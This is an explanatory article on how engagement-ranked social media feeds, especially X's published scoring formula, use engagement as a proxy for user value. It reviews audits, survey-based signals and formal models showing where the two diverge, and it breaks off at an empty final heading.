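# Engagement proxies in content recommendation and their conflict with stated invariants

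## How a content feed is ranked

A recommender system is software that selects a few items to show a particular person from a collection too large to look through. On a social network or video service, it produces a feed, a scrolling list of posts or videos assembled for each user. Older feeds listed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Most large platforms now rank items by predicting how the user will respond to each one and putting those with the best predictions at the top.

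Ranking systems predict engagement, meaning the behaviour that a platform records, such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return visits. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. According to reports from December 2021, TikTok predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether the user would like it or comment. None of these is the same as user value, which is how good the content is for users by their own considered judgement. Platforms rarely measure user value, and they use engagement as a proxy for it, meaning a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its owners or users want.

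*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) recounts that most recommenders in the late 1990s and early 2000s worked by similarity. Someone who liked three films was recommended a fourth that other people who liked those three had also liked. The Netflix Prize, a contest that ran from 2006 to 2010, turned the field towards prediction. Researchers competed to predict how a given user would rate a given film, and were judged by their accuracy on test data. Most platforms today collect records of behaviour rather than ratings, so their models predict behaviour, but they still compute a score for each pair of user and item and sort by it.

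### From request to slate

X (Twitter until July 2023) publishes much of the code behind its For You feed. The notes released with the code in May (X, 2026) describe the stages of a request. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 release, gives many of the settings.

When a user opens the app, the software first gathers a pool of a few thousand candidate posts. One component holds recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Another searches everyone else's posts. For this search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and a second turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score for how well the post matches the user. The posts with the highest scores join the pool. Simple filters then remove duplicates, old posts,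 posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

A ranking model estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it, report it and so on. X's model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, adapted from xAI's language model Grok-1. X's engineers built it so that the estimate for one post cannot depend on which other posts are in the batch. This makes the scores reusable, so a user who refreshes within three minutes may get a feed drawn from the same scored posts.

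The system combines the probabilities into one score per post and then adjusts the scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, a third 43.75 per cent, and so on down to a floor of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 per cent of theirs. A further step weighs score against similarity to keep near-identical posts from crowding the top. The software selects 50 posts, and a separate set of visibility rules then allows each one, covers it with a warning that the user can tap through, or drops it whatever its score. A poor prediction, by contrast, only moves a post down. Following an author removes 26 of the visibility checks on their posts.

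About 35 posts reach the screen. An advertising module places ads beside posts that it classifies as safe for brands, and may reorder ordinary posts to do so. The final ordered set is called the slate. The app logs what the user does with the slate, and the logs become training data for later versions of the model. These data are skewed because users can respond only to what the system showed them. A missing click may reflect lack of exposure rather than lack of interest, and items near the top collect more responses regardless of relevance, as De Pasquale and colleagues point out.

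### The scoring formula

The step that turns many predictions into one number is short enough to write down. For a given user and item,

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

where the sum runs over every action that the model predicts. The probabilities come from machine learning. The weights are settings that the platform's staff choose: positive for actions they want more of, such as likes and shares, and negative for actions like blocking or reporting.

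Suppose a user could see either a video of an unhurried cooking lesson or a clip of one cook insulting another's recipe. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Action | Probability, lesson | Probability, insult | Weight, first setting | Weight, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.20 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 0.01 | 0.06 | 2 | 10 |
| Share | 0.04 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| "Not interested" | 0.01 | 0.02 | −5 | −5 |

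Under the first setting, the lesson scores 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.37 and the insult scores 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.15, so the lesson ranks first. If the weight on replies rises from 2 to 10 and the other weights stay the same, the lesson scores 0.45 and the insult 0.63, which reverses the order. The two tie when the weight is 6.4. The order changes only because the company values replies more, since the user and the model's predictions are the same in both cases.

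In X's August 2026 code, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a report had a weight of −234. As JOPR explains, the formula uses the chance that a particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of likes or reports it has received. People who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes had misread the weights. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report lowers the score by 0.234, about as much as a 47 per cent chance of a like raises it. Rare actions need large weights to have much effect on the score because their predicted chances are so small.

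A post's reach is not necessarily proportional to its score. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned that the tweets' reach might have grown by less than two times or more than four, because reach depends on how users respond to what they see and how the algorithm responds in turn.

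### What X has published

Twitter first released its ranking code on 31 March 2023. It kept the trained models and the data private, since publishing them would have exposed users' behaviour. The engagement weights were not in the code, because staff change them often and store them elsewhere, so the company published them separately. Narayanan thought they were the most important part of the release, because no major platform had disclosed its engagement formula before. A personal site, *Engagement Weight Calculator*, lists a like at 0.5, a retweet at 1, a reply at 13.5 and a reply that the tweet's author engages with at 75. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, had valued a reply at 27 times a retweet. The company revised the weights file at least once soon after the release, which may explain the difference.

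Elon Musk promised on 10 January 2026 to publish X's current system, and X did so on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In *X just open sourced its algorithm*, helloai writes that the 2023 version relied on hundreds of hand-engineered features, which are quantities that engineers define and feed to a model. X reports that it has removed all of them, along with most hand-written rules of thumb, and that the transformer now learns relevance from the sequence of things a user has liked, replied to and shared.

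X predicted ten types of engagement in April 2023 and fifteen by the May 2026 release. Eleven of the fifteen are signs of interest: like, reply, repost, quote, click, profile click, video view, photo expansion, share, dwell (pausing on a post) and following the author. The other four are "not interested", block, mute and report. The 2023 list included a stay of two minutes, but Narayanan found no prediction that a user would merely pause while scrolling. He approved of the omission because optimising for involuntary attention favours material that people stare at but don't choose to share. X now predicts these pauses. By August the weight on the pause itself was zero and each predicted second of viewing added 0.004 to a post's score, so 125 seconds counted as much as a like predicted with certainty.

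X rebuilt its system but still adds up predicted actions, each multiplied by a weight. The May notes gave the formula but not the weights. In August X published more detail so that people could judge for themselves "whether a platform is limiting their reach", according to a statement carried by Social Media Today. A few days later, the outlet reported that a reply, a quote or a share by direct message was now worth about 5 points and a copied link about 20. A reply was therefore worth about 10 times as much as a like, down from 27 times in 2023, when the weights were 13.5 and 0.5.

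The weights have kept changing. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentator's AI-assisted reading of a release from after 24 November 2026, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72. The weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period, so the deduction shrank from about 86 likes to 79 even though its raw value grew. Multiplying every weight by the same amount would not change the order of the raw scores, so a weight is meaningful only relative to the others.

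The same release has labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says that predicted replies no longer count towards the score of a post with the reply label, though Mick could not confirm that the last switch was on. Outsiders also disagree about how many predictions X now uses. JOPR counted about sixty in August, and Mick counts 31 scores. The published code shows the system's overall design clearly but is a much less clear guide to its exact state on a given day.

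### Two levels of optimisation

Nothing in the formula determines whether a reply should be worth 5 or 20. Platforms settle such questions largely by experiment. In an A/B test, engineers assign users at random to two versions of the system, leave them there for some weeks, and compare averages. If people on the existing version spend 30.0 minutes a day in the app and people on the new one 30.3, and the groups are large enough to rule out luck, the change caused the difference, and the company has a reason to adopt it. (Companies usually also watch guardrail metrics, secondary measures that a change is not supposed to worsen.)

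Milli and colleagues describe platforms as using these tests to find the algorithms that best retain users. Twitter's own randomised experiments showed that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the newest-first one. X's code also supports experiments. It can sort every pair of post and viewer into one of a hundred fixed groups and withhold a chosen share of them, though the default share is zero. X has also documented a change in the code that raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and viewer follow each other. Such a change would be a typical candidate for testing.

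Engagement therefore affects the ranking in two ways. Within a single request, the ranking model sorts items by what one user will probably do in the next moments. Over months, developers run tests and keep whichever versions make users as a group stay longer or return more often. These two goals can conflict. A change that reduces clicks might win its test because people who click on fewer poor items come back the next day.

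The tests also limit what a better formula can achieve. A team might replace likes in the score with a prediction of how users would rate each post in a survey. If the company adopts only changes that raise time spent, it will adopt the new formula only if that raises time spent too, and later tests will keep shifting the weights in that direction. An engineer reading the code would see a feed that ranks by predicted survey answers, and could easily miss that the company chose this version because it raised time spent.

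### Why platforms use behaviour

Ranking by behaviour has strong practical advantages. A user who scrolls past a hundred posts gives the platform a hundred records of what did and didn't hold their attention, at almost no cost and without being asked anything. Surveys yield far less data. X's feed has room for one survey, in the twelfth position, and shows it only some of the time. To learn what people thought of individual tweets, Milli and colleagues had to recruit 806 users and ask them about the top ten tweets from each of two timelines. A model that must estimate probabilities for every pairing of user and post needs far more examples. Researchers have tried to optimise directly for satisfaction or long-term retention, but De Pasquale and colleagues report that sparse data and delayed feedback make this difficult. A platform can link a click to a single post within seconds, but it can't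 tell which posts were responsible when a user leaves after three dull months.

Recommenders also generate profit by increasing engagement, De Pasquale and colleagues write, whether as views, likes, re-shares or purchases. On a feed funded by advertising, engagement raises profit mostly by making room for more ads. If one item in nine is an ad, a user who sees 99 items a day instead of 90 sees eleven ads instead of ten, and over a hundred million users that makes a hundred million more ads a day to sell. A like earns nothing in itself, but it is useful because it helps predict what will keep someone scrolling. Time spent and return visits, the measures used to judge A/B tests, are therefore more closely tied to income than most of the actions in the ranking formula.

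Engagement does not always match ad income. X's software looks for brand-safe posts to put ads beside, so a feed full of violent or abusive material would hold attention but offer fewer places to sell ads. But users can see the same ads during a minute they regret as during a minute well spent. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) covers a study which found that X's feed learns what people hate and shows them more of it.

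## Engagement as a proxy for what users value

A user who hates a post may still reply to it, and the ranking formula counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one. Engagement can therefore rise while users get less value. How much this matters depends on how often it happens and whether it affects the posts at the top of the feed.

### What makes a proxy good

A proxy used for ranking only has to put the items the system compares in order of their value to users. If predicted likes understate the value of every post by the same amount, the order stays the same. Predicted replies might rank a set of cooking videos correctly but fail once the set includes political arguments, which may draw more replies than cooking videos that users value equally.

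A good proxy must also keep tracking value after a system starts to optimise it, which is harder. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, write the prediction of any behaviour on a given item as a sum:

prediction = value + bias + noise + effort

Value here means value to the user. Bias covers everything else about the item that makes this user more or less likely to click, like or reply. Noise is error from limited training data, and effort is what the creator does to provoke the behaviour, such as writing a misleading title. A system that sorts by the prediction puts items with a high sum of these four terms at the top of the ranking, where users see them. Those items tend to have more bias, noise and effort than average as well as more value, so their scores overstate their value.

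*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop of 18 experts, including staff from seven platforms, and on leaked company documents. One document is a 2020 analysis of surveys in which Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Posts with very high reach, especially the top one or two per cent, got fewer "good" answers and more "bad" ones than the average post. The surveys covered posts' effect on the world rather than readers' own tastes, but in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg had described the same pattern in those tastes. As posts approach the limit of what Facebook's rules allow, he wrote, people engage with them more "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

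### Four measures that can disagree

Engagement is one of four measures that researchers treat as evidence of what users value. Stated preference is what users say they want when asked. Satisfaction is how they rate a video or a whole session afterwards. Retention is whether they keep coming back over days or months.

Suppose someone with a leaking tap watches a seven-minute repair video twice. Engagement is high, at fourteen minutes of watch time, and so is satisfaction, because the video solved the problem. But the user closes the app and doesn't want more videos like it, because the tap now works. A system that ranked by watch time would fill the feed with plumbing videos. By contrast, a user might reply furiously to a politician's insult, rate the post poorly, and say they don't want to see more like it, but return an hour later to see who answered.

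Even survey questions that sound alike measure different things. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen et al., 2026) reports on a video feed where Meta asked users in 18 countries one of three questions: whether a video was worth their time, how far it matched their interests, or how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with answers about worth and 0.58 with answers about interests, where 1 is perfect agreement. The intention to return correlated more closely with worth for practical and educational videos, and with interests for celebrity, technology and fashion videos.

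Short-term engagement and long-term retention can also move in opposite directions. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook ran the reverse test, removing some of its quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. Within a month those users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected both cases, note that the experiments companies use to approve a change typically run for one or two weeks. In both cases, results from such a short experiment would probably have favoured the worse feed.

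### The Twitter audit

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter between 11 and 27 February 2023 to compare engagement with stated preference. The 806 participants were American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each participant, and covered the page so participants could not read them early. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts each participant followed. Participants then read both sets in shuffled order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

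Earlier research was ambiguous because an angry feed does not prove that the ranking favours anger; the user may have chosen to follow angry people. This design compares the feed with a chronological one, which removes most of that effect. Users might still prefer the angrier tweets from the accounts they follow and have no way to ask for them, so the researchers asked about each tweet.

The table gives the difference between algorithmic and chronological tweets in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the chronological tweets varied.

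| Outcome | Algorithmic minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 SD |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness that the reader felt | +0.12 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Out-group animosity (hostility to the other political side) | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 SD |
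| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 SD |

If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.47 SD would move a typical tweet from the middle of the chronological feed to about the 68th percentile for anger, while a shift of 0.06 SD would move it to about the 52nd percentile for how much the reader wanted it. The algorithm changed the tone of the feed a good deal but, by users' own account, barely improved it. For political tweets, it did worse than showing the newest tweets, even though it kept people on Twitter longer.

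One of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. They expected the algorithmic tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because they reasoned that a company testing for retention would end up with a pleasant feed. Readers instead felt more of all four emotions. Most of the other results rely on readers' judgements of what the tweets' authors were expressing. Readers' own politics could bias those judgements, but labels from the language model GPT-4 produced similar results.

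Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's selection. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because the timeline contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility greatly reduced the hostility without making the feed more one-sided.

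This finding shows that a feed can give users what they want and still work against a wider aim, such as exposing people to opposing views. It is sometimes used as an argument against asking users what they want, but people may sincerely prefer not to hear from their opponents, so it does not show that stated preference is a poor proxy for what they value. The result may also depend on the pool of tweets, about half of which came from an engagement algorithm and which may therefore have contained few civil tweets from the other side. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults who curated their own news feeds kept about as much opposing material as an engagement-maximising feed contained. Their choices also resembled that feed less than a random ordering did.

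The audit has other limits. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey, with 53 per cent aged 18 to 34, compared with 33 per cent in the survey. Answering questions about twenty tweets in a row is tiring and unlike ordinary scrolling. The study measured reactions to single tweets at one moment rather than lasting changes of attitude. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that it has shown them. The third timeline used people's actual answers, which a platform would have to predict for almost every post.

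### Which behaviours go with users' values

The audit treats the algorithm as a whole, so it cannot show which kinds of engagement lead the algorithm away from what users value. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines likes, reposts and replies separately. In September and October 2024, the researchers collected feeds from 715 American users of X. A language model labelled the posts for 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition and obedience to rules, and participants reported how much each value mattered to them.

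Posts from the accounts users followed reflected their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the ranking algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15). This correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

Reposts matched people's values best, at 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans, followed by likes at 0.25 and 0.22. Replies had almost no relation to those values, at −0.07 and 0.06. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts to argue with them, and that the algorithm then shows them more posts of that kind, but they have not tested this causally. Replies were only 6.8 per cent of engagement events, and the labelled data held 961 events from 149 people, so the estimates for replies are based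 on few cases. A post can also be worth reading without expressing the reader's values.

X's published formulas weight replies heavily, although replies are the least informative of the three behaviours if the pattern holds. The company may still have a sound commercial reason for this. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe reported that behaviours requiring more effort, such as longer comments, tend to be more useful for long-term retention. Replies could therefore be a good proxy for whether users come back, even if they are a poor proxy for whether users value the post.

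### Inferring value from behaviour

One response is to keep the behavioural data but use it to learn how each behaviour relates to value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried this with millions of Twitter users, working on notifications about tweets rather than the feed itself. Their model treats whether a user values a notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable. Because the variable is hidden, the method needs an anchor, meaning one behaviour whose relation to value the designers are willing to assume. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

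Under that assumption, the other behaviours can be read through the button:

P(not valued | behaviours) = P(button | behaviours) ÷ P(button | not valued)

Suppose that 4 per cent of users who click a notification but do not value it press the button, and that users who value it never press it (the numbers are invented). If 1 per cent of those who click and then watch the video press the button, a quarter of that group did not value the notification. If 0.4 per cent of those who click and then reply press it, a tenth of that group did not. This calculation works only if dissatisfied users are equally likely to press the button whatever they do after clicking.

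Twitter's logs provide the numerator, but the researchers had to estimate the denominator because the logs don't record who did not value something. They compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones that an algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithmic ones. They call this approach heuristic, so the resulting probabilities are more useful for comparing behaviours than as literal rates of satisfaction.

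In the final model, the chance that a user valued a notification was 65 per cent if they clicked it, 77 per cent if they watched the video, 84 per cent if they followed a link and 93 per cent if they replied. The model also captured combinations of behaviours that a fixed weight for each would miss. A long stay in the app implied a 91 per cent chance of value if the user opened the notification from the phone's home screen, but 64 per cent if they were already in the app and clicked it there.

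The results depended heavily on which links between behaviours the researchers included in their models. The simplest model treated behaviours as unrelated once value was known, and it set nearly every probability to zero. A later model left out the link between clicking a notification and pressing the button to reject it, and most behaviours appeared to be evidence against value. People often click a notification to find out what it is before rejecting it, and the results became plausible when the researchers added the link between the two.

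Milli, Belli and Hardt also tested the model mainly for plausibility, by checking whether the behaviours came out in a sensible order. They listed comparison with users' survey answers as a possible further test. The 93 per cent for replies shows why that comparison matters. Someone who replies in anger has little reason to press "See less often", so the model counts that reply as a sign of value. With this anchor, "valued" means something close to "not unwanted", and a platform would need a different button to capture a richer meaning.

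### Weighing faithfulness against noise

Milli, Pierson and Garg kept the usual weighted sum and asked which weights would serve users best. They define a behaviour's faithfulness as how much higher its predicted rate is, on average, for a more valuable item than for a less valuable one. Its variance measures how noisy the predictions are. A weighted sum ranks the better item first when the gap in faithfulness outweighs the noise, and the weights that make this most likely are

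weight of behaviour ∝ faithfulness ÷ variance

where ∝ means "proportional to". The formula assumes that errors in predicting different behaviours are independent. Suppose that a survey answer has a faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.12, while a like has 0.3 and 0.03. The ratios are 5 and 10, so the like should get twice the weight of the survey answer despite being half as faithful. This is a respectable argument for relying on common behaviours. It has a cost, though, if the easiest behaviours to predict are also the least considered. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that they are, because fast emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent across people than reflective judgements. A formula that rewards low noise would then lean towards impulse unless someone had measured faithfulness well.

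The researchers tested their weights on a dataset of about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. For each month of 2017, they ranked widely viewed links by their like, love, haha, wow, sorry and angry reactions. They compared weights from the formula, weights based on faithfulness alone, and weights that copied Facebook's reported practice of counting every other reaction as five likes. The formula's weights produced the most user value, with less misinformation and links from better-quality sites.

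The claim about user value is the weaker part of the result. The researchers had no survey data, so they defined a "love" reaction as one unit of value and scored every other reaction by its correlation with love. The formula therefore did better at finding links that attract love and reactions correlated with it. The improvements in misinformation and site quality are more persuasive because fact-checkers and outside experts supplied those measures and the formula did not use them.

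### The case for engagement

Defenders of engagement can point out that people use platforms less when their feeds aren't ranked by it. In experiments in 2020, users moved to a mostly chronological feed spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over three months. Twitter users in a long-running chronological group saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention, and platforms told them that the effect lasts for months or years. People who keep returning when they are free to leave are presumably getting something they want, though habit could produce the same figures.

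The share of posts from untrustworthy sources was 70 per cent higher in chronological feeds than in ranked feeds on Facebook, and 20 per cent higher on Instagram. This comparison makes ranking by engagement look somewhat better than it is, because the ranked feeds also included measures that push down low-quality material.

The second argument for using engagement is that the alternatives are weak. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends treating users' chosen settings as the most robust evidence of what they value over time, but concedes that only a fraction of users change them. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when hiding them was optional. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35 per cent left them hidden, so a platform can infer very little about users' preferences from settings they leave unchanged.

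Surveys reach a random sample of users, but they produce few answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predicted survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real ones. Answers also depend on wording, such as whether users are asked if a post makes them angry or if it would make others angry. It is hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales, so YouTube has offered choices from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Most ranking changes do not affect answers about satisfaction with a whole platform enough for an experiment to detect.

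These are good reasons not to rank by surveys alone, but weaker reasons to ignore surveys, because engagement is also a biased sample. A small share of users produces most of the likes and replies, and both users and creators can game these signals. Better ways of asking users what they want can also help. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants approved of 67 per cent of the posts in feeds built from interviews about what they wanted, compared with 60 per cent in a baseline feed. They disapproved of 13 per cent of the posts in the interview-based feeds and 20 per cent in the baseline.

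### Survey signals in working systems

Platforms have few survey answers, so they now train models on those to predict how other users would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used surveys about individual items. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that this improved retention, but Meta has since published some.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests. Of the videos that the company's earlier rules picked out as matches, only 48.3 per cent really were. A model trained on the survey answers raised this precision to 63.2 per cent. The ranking system now modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose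 by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent.

The model uses existing predictions of likes, watch time and other behaviours as its inputs. This supports part of the defence of engagement, since behaviour evidently carries enough information to predict what people will say about a video. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) also reports a strong correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour, though answers are extremely scarce. The surveys help show how to interpret the behaviour.

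Bakhshi and colleagues used the question about whether users would return for more posts like the one they had just seen. They first built a model to predict whether a user would come back the next day. Using 28 days of behavioural history and other data, it was right 78 per cent of the time, and adding the user's answer raised this to 83 per cent. They then trained a simpler model to predict the answer for any user and video. A video gets a fixed boost if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76 per cent, and loses points in proportion to the shortfall if it is below 38 per cent. Between these thresholds, its score does not change.

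In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, with a margin of error almost as large. The effects on unwanted content were bigger, with reports falling by 1.36 per cent and "not interested" clicks by 2.6 per cent. In a 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues presented the question as a way to capture long-term satisfaction and retention. In the published paper, they limit the claim to short-term return and say that the results do not establish longer-term value to users.

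*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that Pinterest, without asking users anything, used people's return visits to content as its signal and improved long-term retention in an experiment on 24 million users. Return visits are still a form of engagement, but they are more deliberate than clicks.

Of the three survey questions Meta compared, whether a video was "worth your time" is the closest to user value, but knowing the answer did not significantly improve predictions of who would return the next day. Knowing whether the video matched the user's interests did not either, although ranking by predicted interest did raise retention in Meta's larger test. One answer may be too little information to predict whether a person will return, even if a better feed would encourage them to. But workshop participants had also told Cunningham and colleagues that only some survey models correlated with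 long-term retention, depending on the wording. A company that tries several wordings and keeps the one that best predicts return visits may therefore discard a better proxy for value.

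## When more engagement leaves the user worse off

Twitter's ranked feed kept people on the platform longer than the newest-first feed, yet the 2023 audit found that it chose political tweets that readers wanted less. Two mathematical models explain how this can happen even when the company doesn't want to exploit anyone. In one, users have trouble stopping, and in the other, the company's score leaves out something that matters.

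### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Guests at a party may finish a bowl of potato chips that they meant only to taste. A host who concludes that they love chips will refill the bowl, when some of them would rather the host took it away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to introduce a model of a user scrolling through a feed one item at a time. If an item appeals to the user's impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides. The model has four quantities:

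- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while that self is still interested.
- *W* is what the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still getting something from the feed. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W more than the alternative. The user then wants to leave, but can't do so until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The chance of at least one unwanted item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, which gives an average of p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p) unwanted items. Each of these wastes time worth W. Adding the two phases gives

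expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here means the value of the session to the reflective self, minus what the same time would have been worth elsewhere. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If utility would be negative, the user stays away, and both session length and utility are zero.

Suppose that W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and that the company tries out more and more moreish content.

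| Moreishness (p) | Expected session length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

The company would see sessions grow by half before the user left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this pattern does not depend on the specific numbers used. When only p changes, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with exactly zero utility. They compare the sudden exit to going cold turkey and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

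If the company improved the feed instead, so that p stayed at 0 and q rose to 0.92, sessions would average 12.5 items and utility would rise to 6.25. Sessions also average 12.5 items if q stays at 0.9 and p rises to about 0.71, but utility is then only 2.5. The two changes would score equally well in an A/B test that measured session length.

Longer sessions can leave even users with perfect self-control worse off. A long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching when one short video would have been enough. In the model, such a series has a higher q and a lower v. With q = 0.95, v = 1.2 and no moreishness, sessions average 20 items and utility is 4, compared with 10 items and a utility of 5 in the first row of the table. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best available feed, it must either be more moreish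 or hold the user's interest for longer with less valuable items.

### Content that is both moreish and worthwhile

Some content is hard to put down because it is good, and a company that avoided everything moreish would deprive users of it. The model can represent this by letting value rise with moreishness, for example with v = 1.5 + 0.4p and the other numbers unchanged. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, sessions lengthen from 10 items to 11 and utility rises from 5 to 6. Above 0.5, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.9, when sessions are 18.6 items long.

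The objection is therefore correct for the first part of the range. This makes the second part harder to notice, because the company will have learned from its early experiments that longer sessions mean happier users. Any user surveys it ran at the start would have shown the same thing.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that maximising engagement is nearly optimal for the user if no content is very moreish and all content has roughly the same value. Suppose that p never exceeds 0.05, that v stays within 0.01 of 1.5, and that sessions on the best feed average 10 items. Choosing the feed with the longest sessions then lowers the user's utility by at most about 0.28. If v can vary by 0.1, that limit rises to about 2.1, a large part of the roughly 5 at stake. An app that offers only language lessons might meet both conditions, but a general feed that mixes lessons, gossip and political arguments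 probably does not.

### How well the assumptions hold

In the model, the reflective self's judgement counts as the user's real preference, so an item watched on impulse is worth nothing. That is too strict if people enjoy such items. If each unwanted item gave pleasure worth 0.6, the four unwanted items at p = 0.8 would lower utility by 1.6 instead of 4, leaving it at 3.4 instead of 1. Increasing moreishness would still make the user worse off, though more slowly, as long as the items were worth less than the alternative.

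Some evidence suggests that people use these platforms more than they would like. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier. These experiments do not show how large p is on any real feed.

Other simplifications seem to matter less. In the model, the reflective self loses interest all at once, but Kleinberg and colleagues found similar behaviour in a version where interest fades gradually. They also assume the mix of content stays the same throughout a session, which is reasonable if users see only a small part of a large pool. A feed that adapts after every refresh would break this assumption, as would a user whose habits change.

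A more important assumption is that the company sees only session length. Real companies can also ask people how long they want to spend on the app. In the example with p = 0.8, users would say 10 items but see 14, and the gap would reveal the moreishness. Design changes can also reveal it. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

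Surveys taken after each session are easier to misread. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, once sessions are long enough, longer ones are better for the user when q is greater than p and worse when p is greater than q. At p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, utility rises with length beyond about nine items, because users have usually stayed interested in very long sessions. A company that saw this pattern might conclude that its feed was healthy, even though the average user would be getting a fifth of the utility that a feed without moreishness would provide. The company would learn more by checking whether changes that lengthen sessions raise or lower the survey answers.

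### What the score leaves out

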